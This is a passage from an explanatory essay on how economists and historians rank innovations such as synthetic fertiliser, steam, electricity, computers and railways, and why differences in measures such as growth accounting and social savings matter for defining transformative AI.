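# Why rankings of historically important innovations disagree, and what that means for defining transformative AI

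## What it means to rank innovations, and why transformative AI depends on it

Economists, historians and journalists judge the importance of past innovations in several ways, and their rankings often disagree. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser is one example. Crops need nitrogen, but they cannot use the gas that makes up most of the air. In the early twentieth century the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn that gas into ammonia, which plants can use, and Carl Bosch made the process work on an industrial scale. The website Science Heroes, in *The People Behind the Discoveries*, credits the resulting fertiliser with saving 2.3 billion lives and ranks it first among 56 discoveries, with more than twice the figure for blood transfusion in second place. In 2013 *The Atlantic* asked a panel of twelve scientists, historians and technologists which innovations since the wheel had done most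 to shape modern life. *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel* (Fallows, 2013) reported that nitrogen fixation came eleventh, one place below the steam engine.

Neither placing is a mistake. The website counts people who would otherwise have died. The panel weighed effects of every kind, so a device that never saved a life can rank above an invention that feeds billions. Others have ranked fertiliser differently again. Smil (1999), a geographer writing in *Nature*, called ammonia synthesis the most important invention of the twentieth century, ahead of aeroplanes, nuclear energy and computers, because the world's population could not have grown from 1.6 billion to six billion without it. Husick (2008), in *From Stone to Silicon*, included fertiliser in "farming", seventh of his 25 innovations. He describes farming as a chain running from the domestication of the dog to the high-yield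 crops of the 1960s. An innovation's rank therefore depends on the measure used and on where the person ranking decides that one innovation ends and the next begins.

Historians' disagreement over how to rank innovations also matters to people who study the future of AI, because they define one of their main concepts, transformative AI, by comparison with the great transitions of the past.

### The terms

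An invention is a new idea or prototype, while an innovation is a new technique or product that someone has put to use. The OECD's *Concepts for measuring innovation* (2018), a chapter of the manual that guides official innovation surveys, counts something as an innovation once it is implemented. Fagerberg's *Innovation* (2003) sets the point slightly later, at the first commercial use. Ammonia synthesis has clear dates for both invention and innovation. On 2 July 1909, Haber demonstrated his apparatus to chemists from the German company BASF, and it produced liquid ammonia for about five hours. BASF began commercial production on 9 September 1913, after Bosch had solved the engineering problems of a process that needed more than a hundred atmospheres of pressure. That four-year gap is short compared with the several decades that Fagerberg says are not unusual. Often an invention is delayed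 because something else it needs is missing. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, had ideas for an aeroplane but no engine to power it.

It is hard to measure an innovation's effect from its beginning because the beginning is often hard to date. Smil counts ammonia synthesis among the few breakthroughs that have a precise date, but writers differ even on this one. Haber filed his patent in 1908 and demonstrated the process in 1909, and the first factory opened in 1913, while *The Atlantic* dates it to 1918, the year of his Nobel Prize. Most innovations are much harder to date. Fagerberg quotes the economists Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg, who thought it "a serious mistake" to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a particular day. They argued that later improvements may matter far more than the first version.

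Diffusion, the spread of an innovation through an economy or population after its first use, can be very slow. Smil (1999), in *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture*, reports that inorganic fertiliser supplied less than 2 per cent of the nitrogen that China's crops received in 1950, 37 years after the first ammonia plant opened, and 75 per cent by the late 1990s. Even in the United States, fewer than half of corn fields received any inorganic nitrogen in 1950, compared with more than 99 per cent at the end of the century. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, conclude that diffusion, more than invention or innovation, sets the pace of economic and productivity growth.

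Total factor productivity (TFP) is the broad measure of productivity that economists use most. TFP growth is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of growth in capital and labour. If output rises by 3 per cent in a year, and extra machines and working hours account for two percentage points of that, TFP grew by 1 per cent. Economists often read this remainder as a sign of better technique, though it also includes anything else the subtraction misses.

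TFP and lives saved can come apart completely. Imagine a fertiliser whose only effect was to let twice as many people live and work, each with the same equipment and the same output as before. Output, labour and capital would all double, and TFP would not move. (Real fertiliser also raised what each hectare yields, so some of its effect should appear in the productivity statistics. But the point stands: an innovation can keep a great many people alive and leave only a faint mark there.)

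Claiming that an innovation had an effect requires comparing the actual world with an imagined one that lacks it, called the counterfactual. In a removal counterfactual, the innovation is permanently absent, and people either do without it or use the next-best substitute. In a delay counterfactual, it arrives some years later.

Small choices in the counterfactual change the answer a lot. In the same lecture, Smil estimated that farming all the cropland of the 1990s with the methods of 1900 could feed no more than 53 per cent of the world's six billion people on the meagre diets of 1900, and only about 40 per cent on the average diets of the 1990s. So either 47 or 60 per cent of humanity depended on synthetic nitrogen, depending on the diet assumed. In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, Erisman, Sutton, Galloway and colleagues (2008) assumed that other improvements would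 have raised farm productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000 without the extra nitrogen, and estimated that fertiliser was feeding 44 per cent of the world by 2000.

Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) considers two substitutes, more legumes (whose roots host bacteria that capture nitrogen) and more manure, and concludes that neither could have come close to replacing synthetic fertilizer. Much of today's manure exists only because animal feed was grown with synthetic nitrogen.

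All of these estimates are based on a world where nobody ever discovers ammonia synthesis, so they measure the importance of the process rather than the importance of Haber's discovering it. If another chemist would have found it ten years after Haber, his own contribution was to speed up its discovery by ten years, which might be modest because farmers used so little fertiliser before 1950.

A related problem is attribution, or how to divide credit for one outcome among several innovations or people that were all needed for it. Science Heroes credits the full 2.3 billion to the method and again to the engineering, and it lists the high-yield wheat of the Green Revolution separately, at 245 million. But Norman Borlaug, who led the development of that wheat, said of the Green Revolution that chemical fertiliser was "the fuel that has powered its forward thrust". Much of the extra harvest would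 be lost without the seed, and much would be lost without the fertiliser. Anyone counting has to choose how to split the harvest between them, because no fact about the harvest determines the split.

The last term is general purpose technology, which economists shorten to GPT (no relation to the AI models of that name). In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) follow the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues in defining it as a technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually has wide use, many uses and many spillover effects. Steam, electricity and the computer are standard examples. Synthetic ammonia probably does not qualify, since about four-fifths of it goes into fertiliser. The label describes a kind of technology and is a poor guide to how much a technology mattered. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point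 out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations, although few people would call them a general purpose technology.

### The scale behind the definition

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he reached the definition by asking what the most significant developments in history had been and whether AI could compare. That is a sensible question for a funder choosing priorities, but it leaves a good deal open as a test of whether something has happened. Calling one change "more significant than" another requires some quantity in which they differ. The definition works only if people can rank historical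 changes, with the industrial revolution near the top, and then place AI in the same ranking.

The industrial revolution seems to belong near the top. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He drew the charts because most people who met the definition of transformative AI took it to mean something far smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business reports. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank the industrial revolution above electricity and the internal combustion engine, although they complain that nobody has made clear what "comparable to" it would mean. The agricultural revolution, the other half of the yardstick, is harder to rank because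 it mostly came before recorded history, so Muehlhauser has no data for it and leaves it out.

Disagreement among rankings may not undermine the definition of transformative AI, which requires only that the measures agree about the few largest changes, not about whether fertiliser mattered more than the steam engine. Perhaps they do agree about the largest past changes, which is the best reason to think that the definition can survive its vagueness. But AI could still do well on one measure and badly on another, as fertiliser does. If AI doubled the speed of scientific research but life expectancy hardly moved for twenty years, agreement about the industrial revolution would not settle whether AI had been transformative.

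Another difficulty is that most measures of importance assess single innovations, but the industrial revolution was a period in which many innovations arrived and contributed to one another. The steam engine's tenth place in *The Atlantic*, for example, is not the rank of the industrial revolution. Applying Karnofsky's definition therefore requires measuring a whole transition and then deciding how much of it AI brought about, which raises the attribution problem again on a larger scale.

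Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two claims. The first is that AI is becoming a general purpose technology, like electricity and the computer, with broad effects that unfold gradually. The second is that AI could prove revolutionary if it replaced human labour in most domains, a change he finds most similar to the Neolithic (agricultural) and industrial revolutions. Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's ordering, AI could match electricity and still fall short of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

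### Defining, confirming and warning

People want a measure of importance for different reasons. Some want to define what would count as transformative AI, some want to confirm afterwards that it has happened, and some want a warning while there is still time to act. A measure can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another.

A definition based on an innovation's effects can help confirm a transformation without giving warning of it. Suppose that someone in 1909 had defined a "nitrogen revolution" as synthetic fertiliser growing the food of a third of humanity. This is a fairly good definition, because it is clear and concerns something people have reason to care about. Researchers can also use it to confirm the event, though with some difficulty. Smil and others estimated the share, but each had to make assumptions about diets and rival techniques. The definition would still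 have been useless as a warning. An observer in China in 1950 would have found almost nothing to report, and by the time the share reached a third, hundreds of millions of people would already have depended on the fertiliser factories.

A count of ammonia plants would have given a better warning, since factories must be built before farmers can use their fertilizer. But nobody would define a revolution in human nutrition by the number of factories. The count would also have misled at times, because in 1916, during the First World War, most of the ammonia from German plants went into explosives.

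Other innovations show the same lag. The OECD manual notes that an innovation's value is uncertain and that people can fully assess it only some time after implementation. It adds that the standard framework for national statistics has no single measure of economic or social value. Measures of realised impact will therefore tend to be more useful for confirming an innovation's importance than for warning of it in advance.

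The lag could be a problem for AI. Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution would be more or less "locked in" by the end of its forecast period, though it did not necessarily expect the impact itself to arrive by then. If he is right, the decisive event could happen before economic statistics showed much. Karnofsky seems to have seen a version of this problem, because he added a second, more detailed definition, based largely on what AI systems can do, partly to help people judge whether transformative AI had been developed yet.

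A threshold is a value of a measure at which a definition is met or someone has to act. A warning indicator is a measure that changes before the impact it signals, early enough for people to respond. A threshold that defines an event should track what matters, but it loses little if the data arrive ten years late. A warning indicator can be useful despite a fair number of false alarms, but it is useless if it comes late.

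People have ranked past innovations with five kinds of measure, which differ in how they treat the counterfactual, the world without the innovation. Growth accounting attributes shares of economic growth to capital, labour, total factor productivity (TFP) and, in some versions, a particular technology. Social savings estimate the extra resources needed to provide the same service in a given year without the innovation, assuming people would have used the next-best substitute. Counts of lives saved usually assume that the innovation was simply absent. Estimates of counterfactual timing assume that it would have arrived later and measure the delay. The fifth kind consists of expert lists, public polls and patent measures, which often leave the counterfactual unstated. An exception is Fallows, who compared anaesthesia with the personal computer by asking himself, "Which would I miss more if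 it didn't exist?"

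## Growth accounting: how much a technology added to productivity

Growth accounting starts from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Robert Solow gave this remainder its modern interpretation in 1957, and economists still call it the Solow residual. An extension of the method can credit part of a country's growth to one technology. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used it to compare steam, electricity and information technology on a single scale.

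### The residual

The method starts from a production function, a formula for the output that an economy gets from its inputs:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A is TFP, which raises output without any increase in the inputs, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output responds to capital. Taking growth rates and rearranging gives the residual:

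$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} - s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

The symbol Δ means the change over a year, so ΔY/Y is the growth rate of output. Owners of capital receive a share s_K of national income, and workers receive a share s_L. These shares stand in for α and 1 − α, assuming that competitive markets pay each input what it adds to output. In the earlier example, output grew by 3 per cent and TFP by 1 per cent. That would happen if capital grew by 3 per cent and earned a third of income, while labour grew by 1.5 per cent and earned two thirds. Capital and labour would then each account for one percentage point of output growth.

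The residual can include gains that don't come from better technique. In an example from Crafts and Woltjer's *Growth accounting in economic history* (2021), farmers who plough new land produce more with the same labour and capital, and the gain goes into TFP unless economists count land as an input. The residual's size also depends on how carefully economists measure the inputs. Solow attributed seven-eighths of the growth in American output per worker between 1909 and 1949 to the residual. For the later twentieth century, economists who count a better-educated worker as more labour, and measure the services that capital provides, attribute only about a fifth to TFP. Part of the gap arises because TFP grew unusually fast in Solow's period, and part because the later estimates measure inputs more carefully.

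A more basic problem for ranking innovations is that a single residual for the whole economy cannot show which technology produced it. The residual also leaves out much of a technology's effect, because people buy technologies as machines, and growth accounting counts machines as capital. When a mill owner installs a steam engine, for example, the engine adds to capital (K).

### Crediting one technology

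Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, got round both problems with a formula that the economists Oliner and Sichel had applied to computers. It divides capital in two and TFP in two. With T for the technology and O for everything else, it is:

$$\frac{\Delta (Y/L)}{Y/L} = s_T\frac{\Delta (K_T/L)}{K_T/L} + \gamma\left(\frac{\Delta A}{A}\right)_T + s_O\frac{\Delta (K_O/L)}{K_O/L} + \varphi\left(\frac{\Delta A}{A}\right)_O$$

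The left-hand side is the growth of labour productivity, or output per worker. K_T is the capital that embodies the technology, such as steam engines or computers, and K_O is all other capital. s_T and s_O are the shares of national income that go to the owners of each. The two ΔA/A terms are TFP growth in the sector that makes the technology and in the rest of the economy. The weights γ and φ are each sector's sales as a share of GDP.

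The first two terms on the right are the technology's contribution. Economists call the first capital deepening because it measures the effect of giving each worker more of the technology. The second measures the effect of the technology becoming cheaper to supply.

In Britain between 1870 and 1910, for example, stationary steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and income from the engines was about 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a capital deepening contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year.

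Crafts inferred the TFP term from costs, reasoning that if input prices stay constant, a fall in the cost of steam power means that suppliers are using fewer resources to produce it. A horsepower cost £8.0 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, counting coal, labour, depreciation and interest. In 1900 prices those figures are £7.9 and £4.0, a fall of 1.7 per cent a year. The saving of £3.9 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to £37.67 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Some historians use this figure, the social saving, as a measure of importance in its own right. Spread over forty years, the saving adds 0.05 percentage points to annual growth, which brings the engines' total contribution to 0.14 points.

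The costs come from a benchmark textile mill in a district with cheap coal, so they may not apply to other places or industries, though they closely match the typical American experience.

Crafts made the same calculation for earlier periods and added railways, which at first depended wholly on steam.

| Period | Growth of steam horsepower per worker (% a year) | Engines' share of national income (%) | Contribution of engines (points a year) | Contribution of railways (points a year) | Total (points a year) |
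|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity growth during the decades usually called the industrial revolution, and even at its peak its contribution was too small to dominate British growth. Railways contributed more than factory engines until 1870. Steam's estimated contribution falls after 1870 partly because Crafts's earlier estimates left out steamships, which became economic for long voyages only late in the century. The journal version of *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2004) includes them, which raises the total to 0.41 percentage points a year in 1850–70 and 0.31 in 1870–1910.

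### How steam, electricity and computers compare

On the same formula, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90, of which 0.41 was capital deepening and 0.27 was TFP growth in making the equipment. This was well above steam's contribution in its best period, and it rose to 1.79 points during the boom of the late 1990s.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts estimated that electricity added 0.56 points a year in the United States in 1899–1929, which put it between the two. About 0.30 of this came from capital deepening in power stations and electrical equipment, 0.06 from TFP growth in the industries that supplied them, and the remaining 0.20 from spillovers, meaning gains in the factories that used electricity. Crafts meant these figures to be generous. For instance, he had no capital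 shares from before 1925, so he applied the 1925 shares to the whole period, although electrical equipment was a smaller part of the capital stock in earlier years.

Twenty years later, Crafts and Woltjer put electricity at 0.10 points a year in 1899–1919 and 0.14 in 1919–29, or 0.37 with spillovers. The 2001 paper had given 0.98 for the 1920s, also with spillovers. Crafts and Woltjer call their electricity figures tentative, partly because it is hard to measure the growth of electrical capital while allowing for changes in quality. Their figures for steam are 0.30 in 1830–70 and 0.31 in 1870–1910. Electricity therefore outranked steam in the earlier estimates, but steam ranks higher in the later ones unless the 1920s spillovers are included.

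An annual rate also does not show how long a contribution lasted. In 2003 Crafts thought it was too early to say whether the total effect of information technology would exceed that of steam. Multiplying the 2021 rates by the years they cover gives a rough answer. Steam added about 24 per cent to British labour productivity over the eighty years to 1910, and information technology added about 35 per cent to American labour productivity over the 38 years to 2012. Electricity added only about 8 per cent between 1899 and 1941, even including its spillovers in the 1920s. Information technology has the largest total, but the periods end at dates set by the data, and people kept finding uses for electricity after 1941.

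Another way to compare the technologies is by the share of growth in their own time that each accounts for. These shares are similar in the 2001 estimates, where electricity accounts for 28 per cent of the growth in American output per person in 1899–1929 and information technology for 30 per cent in 1974–90. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the same two technologies by other criteria. They found that Americans adopted electricity more broadly, while information technology seemed more "revolutionary" as a technology.

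### Why the gains came so late

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam's contribution to growth peaked in 1850–70. In 2003, Crafts put the lag at about 80 years, while Crafts and Woltjer put it at nearly 100, presumably because they measured to a later point in the peak period.

Early steam engines were expensive to run. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century burned 2. Water power remained cheaper for many users until high-pressure engines arrived, and as late as 1830 steam supplied no more of Britain's power than water did. High-pressure engines needed stronger boilers, which became economic in textile mills only in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power,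 and farming used hardly any.

Electricity's main boost to American growth came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. In a passage that appears in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the economic historian Paul David blames the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for water and steam. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the central system that carried mechanical power to every machine. In the 1920s they began to adopt unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor. A factory no longer had to be arranged around its power source, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and lay out the machines to suit the flow of materials. TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5 per cent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 per cent in the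 1920s.

In 1987, Solow posed a puzzle: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Computer and Dynamo*, David responded by comparing the computer to the dynamo and urging people to take a suitably long view of information technology and productivity. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon, given that information technology's contribution had grown faster than that of steam or electricity.

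Part of the lag comes from the way growth accounting calculates a technology's contribution. For steam, the formula multiplies growth in horsepower per worker by the share of national income attributed to engines. Steam horsepower per worker grew at about 4 or 5 per cent a year in every period from 1760 to 1910, but the income share rose from 0.1 to 2.2 per cent, which raised the capital deepening contribution of engines from 0.004 to 0.09 percentage points. A new technology has a small share by definition, so its contribution will look negligible while it remains a small part of the economy, however quickly it is spreading. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, draws on Crafts's work on steam to argue that AI's full effect may also take time, though perhaps less than steam's.

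### How prices change the ranking

National accounts record how much people spend on computers. To estimate how much computing they bought, statisticians divide that spending by a price index, and the result depends on how the index treats improvements in quality. If a new computer costs the same as last year's model but is twice as fast, a traditional index may show no change in price, while a quality-adjusted (hedonic) index shows a large fall. With the hedonic index, the stock of computers and TFP in making them both appear to grow faster, which raises both parts of the technology's contribution.

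In a footnote, Crafts estimated how much quality-adjusted prices changed the measured contribution of information technology to growth. American statisticians used quality-adjusted prices for computers while their British counterparts still used traditional methods, and the American price index fell faster by 7.3 percentage points a year in 1979–89 and by 8.8 points in 1989–94. For software, the gap was only 0.6 points in 1979–89. He inferred that quality adjustment had added a little under 0.1 points a year to the capital deepening contribution of information technology and a similar amount to its TFP contribution.

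Without the adjustment, the figure for 1974–90 drops from 0.68 to about 0.5. Crafts noted in 2001 that a correction of this size would leave information technology's contribution far ahead of steam's but fairly similar to his estimate for electricity, so its lead over electricity could have been a result of better statistics. That looks less likely on the revised figures. Crafts and Woltjer report that adjusting electric motor prices for quality would probably not bring electricity's contribution anywhere near that of information technology.

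Steam is harder to correct because nobody has a quality-adjusted price index for steam engines. Crafts measured the stock of engines by their horsepower, which captures some of the improvement. He points out that steam had nothing like the rapid, sustained improvement in computer chips (Moore's Law), so even a perfect index would probably show prices falling much more slowly than they did for computers.

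The economist William Nordhaus used artificial light to show how much an ordinary price index can miss. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he experimented with wood fires, oil lamps and a light meter to measure the cost of illumination, regardless of its source. People have bought light as firewood, lamp oil, candles and electricity, so an index that follows the price of each product can miss changes in the price of light. The article draws a parallel with air travel. If travellers willingly pay twice as much to fly instead of sailing, it makes little sense to record that the price of the journey has doubled, because flying is faster and more convenient.

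In their later study of Britain, *Seven centuries of energy services*, Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that lighting in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had cost in 1800, while GDP per head had risen fifteenfold. The cost fell by an average of about 4 per cent a year, more than twice as fast as the cost of steam power fell in 1870–1910. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* draws on their study and on later work by Fouquet, and reports a 16,000-fold decline in the cost of lighting since the fourteenth century.

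This is a more serious problem than the one with computers. If the official index misses most of the fall in the price of light, the gain is missing from Y, the growth that the method divides up. The method then can't attribute the gain to any technology, and refining the formula cannot recover it.

### Spillovers and the missing counterfactual

Crafts's estimates for steam leave out spillovers, because economists have no agreed way to measure them. His 2001 estimate for electricity includes them only because other researchers had estimated them for one decade. David and Gavin Wright compared industries that had adopted unit drive to different degrees, and concluded that it added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in American manufacturing in the 1920s. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the economy, so Crafts scaled this down to 0.7 points a year for the economy as a whole. More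 than two thirds of electricity's estimated contribution in that decade therefore comes from a single regression across industries.

Steam's spillovers are hard to measure, but it is easier to estimate an upper bound. Textiles are the most obvious place to look for spillovers, but the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. For his upper bound, Crafts credited steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, which comes to 0.22 percentage points a year. Even with this added, steam contributed less than information technology did before 1995.

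The bound covers only the years to 1860, but spillovers from steam may have been larger after that. In *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg studied the Corliss engine, a more efficient design that helped steam overtake water power in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Water power had tied factories to places with suitable rivers. Using data on engine and waterwheel locations, they show that the Corliss engine helped move industry from the countryside into large cities, where firms gained from being close to one another. Crafts's formula counts gains like these in its last term, TFP growth in the rest of the economy, and not as part of steam's contribution.

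Spillovers make the estimates too low, but another omission could make them too high. Crafts says that his method does not show how much faster productivity grew because of a technology. It measures the contribution of the engines and computers that people bought, without accounting for what they would have bought instead. Some of the money that British investors put into railways would otherwise have gone into other things that also raised output, an effect economists call crowding out. Railways may also have made some other investments more profitable, which is the opposite effect, crowding in. Working out the balance would require a model of the economy without the technology.

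The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that a new technology should get no credit for capital deepening, since the same money would have earned a normal return elsewhere, so only the TFP term should count. Applying his rule to Crafts's figures greatly narrows the gaps between technologies. Information technology's contribution in 1974–90 falls from 0.68 to 0.27 percentage points, and steam's in 1850–70, including steamships, falls from 0.41 to 0.21. Electricity's in 1899–1929 falls from 0.56 to 0.26 with the spillover included and to 0.06 without it. As Crafts says, his main conclusions about steam survive, since its contribution still peaks after 1850 and is still smaller than information technology's. But information technology's lead is now only a few hundredths of a percentage point, which is less than the effect of the quality-adjusted prices.

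Fogel's rule also assumes that investors would always have had something equally good to invest in. That is reasonable for a single missing technology, but less so for a cluster of innovations that made most of the profitable investments of their time possible.

Growth accounting may miss still more of a technology whose main effect is to make invention easier. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argued that the essence of the first industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the long-run rate of technological progress, and that AI might do the same by making research more productive. The formula counts the contribution of a technology's own machines and the falling cost of producing them, but it would attribute the later inventions that the technology made possible, perhaps decades afterwards, to other technologies.

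### Hulten's theorem

The weight γ in Crafts's formula comes from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Hulten's theorem states that when one industry becomes slightly more productive, the effect on total output is the industry's sales as a share of GDP, multiplied by its productivity gain:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = \frac{S_i}{\text{GDP}} \times \frac{\Delta A_i}{A_i}$$

S_i is the sales of industry i, and ΔA_i/A_i is the growth of its TFP. If an industry's sales are 2 per cent of GDP and it becomes 10 per cent more productive, output rises by 0.2 per cent. The weights, which are each industry's sales divided by GDP, add up to more than one because firms sell to one another as well as to consumers.

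The theorem is surprising because, under perfect competition, the effect of a small change does not depend on how easily buyers can find substitutes or how long the supply chains are. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that one might expect these to matter. Every buyer values the last unit of a product at its price, so sales already measure what a little more of it is worth. If a supermarket chain and the entire electricity industry had the same sales, the theorem would put the same value on a 1 per cent improvement in either.

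Growth accounting can also make a very large improvement look modest. If British households had spent a steady 1 per cent of their income on lighting since 1800, a 4 per cent annual fall in the price of light would have added 0.04 points a year to real income, or about 8 per cent over two centuries. That is a respectable gain, but a reader would not guess from it that light had become three thousand times cheaper.

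Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed that Hulten's theorem can fail badly when a shock is large. Their main example is oil, which had sales of about 2 per cent of world GDP in 1972. After a series of supply shocks, including the Arab oil embargo and the Iranian revolution, the share was almost 8 per cent by 1980, because people could not easily do without oil and paid far more for it when supply fell. A shock of the same size would therefore have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Using the 1972 share to estimate the damage from the whole episode would have given an underestimate by a factor of about three.

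The theorem still holds for each small step of a large shock, but the right weight changes from one step to the next. If an input is hard to replace, its weight rises as it gets scarcer and falls as it gets cheaper, so using the initial weight tends to exaggerate the benefit of a large improvement. If people respond to a falling price by buying much more, the weight rises instead, and the initial weight understates the benefit. The share of American income going to information technology capital almost doubled, from 3.3 per cent in 1974–90 to 6.3 per cent in 1996–2001, so a forecast of its contribution based on the earlier share would have been too low. Growth accountants avoid most of this error by using a new share for each period, but they can do so only once the period is over.

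The theorem can also fail when competition is imperfect, which matters for innovations because new products often come from new suppliers. Baqaee and his colleagues studied Belgian manufacturers and found that when 1 per cent of a firm's suppliers disappeared, its unit costs rose by about 0.3 per cent. New suppliers lowered costs by a similar amount. Under perfect competition, both effects should be zero. They estimate that supplier turnover could account for about half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018, a contribution that standard growth accounting does not identify.

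For ranking innovations, the failure with large shocks is probably the more important one, because a removal counterfactual is the largest possible shock. Suppose that sales of synthetic nitrogen fertiliser came to half a per cent of world GDP. The theorem would value a 10 per cent improvement in making it at 0.05 per cent of world output, which is sensible. With the same weight, the complete loss of fertiliser would reduce output by only half a per cent, about two months of growth at 3 per cent a year, whereas Smil's estimates imply that around half of humanity would have nothing to eat.

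## Social savings: what an economy would lose without a technology

To calculate a technology's social saving, an economist has to decide what people would have used instead and how much more the same service would have cost. Growth accounting doesn't require this comparison. Fogel devised the measure to test a claim about American railways, forty years before Crafts used it for steam.

American railways are still the best example of how the social savings measure works. Economists have estimated what the United States would have lost without them in 1890, and the estimates range from 2.7 per cent of output to about 27 per cent. Since the country, year and technology are the same, the estimates differ mainly because the economists made different assumptions about the world without railways.

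### Fogel's calculation

Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, pointed out that the shift of freight from boats to railways is very weak evidence that railways were indispensable to American growth. Historians had commonly treated them as indispensable, partly because boats carried six times as much freight as railways in the early 1850s, while railways carried five times as much as boats by 1889. But a small difference in cost can cause such a shift. If a Chicago merchant makes nine cents on a bushel of wheat and rail becomes two cents a bushel cheaper than water, switching to rail raises his profit by 22 per cent, so he and his competitors switch at once. The country gains only two cents a bushel, or about $3.3 million a year on all the wheat in long-distance trade.

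The size of the gain depends on how much cheaper the new technology is and how much people use it:

$$\text{Social saving} = (P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}) \times Q_{\text{with}}$$

The social saving from a technology is the price of the service without it minus the price with it, multiplied by the quantity people actually used. In *Social savings*, Leunig (2010) gives the example of a million people who pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, a saving of $2 million. Historians use prices in place of costs because they can rarely find the costs themselves.

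Fogel first applied this method to the wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from Midwestern market cities, such as Chicago and St. Louis, to the East and South. He estimated what it would have cost to send the 1890 tonnage entirely by water. Freight charges alone would have been $38 million lower than they actually were. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles against 926 by rail, but their rates per mile were low enough to make the total lower.

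He then added the costs that the freight charges left out. Cargo lost on the way came to $6 million, and moving goods between vessels came to $16 million. Wagons to cities without a waterway would have cost $20 million, and the canals and river works that governments had paid for came to $18 million a year. The largest item was $48 million for interest and storage on the goods merchants would have had to keep in stock. They would have needed about half a year's shipments because boats were slower than trains and the waterways closed for five months of the year.

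These items turn the $38 million loss into a saving of $70 million. That is a little over half a per cent of gross national product (GNP, an older measure similar to GDP), which was about $12 billion. Fogel rounded this up to 1 per cent. He calculated that the saving would have been only 1.3 per cent of GNP even if the railways had carried everything free.

The result depends almost entirely on whether the counterfactual includes boats. If wagons had been the only alternative, at about 25 cents per ton-mile against less than a cent by rail, moving the same goods would have cost roughly $4 billion more, over a third of GNP. If boats were also available, the railways' contribution to this trade was slight. The counterfactual should include boats because nearly all the cities involved were on navigable water.

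Railroads were harder to replace on the short hauls from farms to market cities, because many farms were far from water. Fogel added these hauls in his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. Leunig reports that replacing wagons accounts for 85 per cent of the saving there, although most of the mileage would have been by canal without railroads.

The rule about shipping the same goods also overstated the loss for remote farms. Hauling a crop by wagon could cost several times what the crop was worth, but a railway cannot be worth more to a field each year than the field's harvest. Fogel therefore made two estimates. In the alpha estimate, farmers ship everything as before, whatever it costs. In the beta estimate, they abandon land too remote to be worth farming, and the country loses the value of that land instead of paying for the wagons. The version of his total for farm goods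 that later economists usually cite is 2.7 per cent of output. A rough extension of the alpha estimate to all freight, but not to passengers, gave at most 4.7 per cent.

### Why Fogel thought the figure was too high

Fogel regarded his estimates as upper bounds because they assumed that, without railways, Americans would still have shipped the same goods between the same places. They could instead have grown more food in the East and South, or moved some workers out of farming. They would have done so only if it was cheaper than shipping by boat, so adjusting would have reduced the loss.

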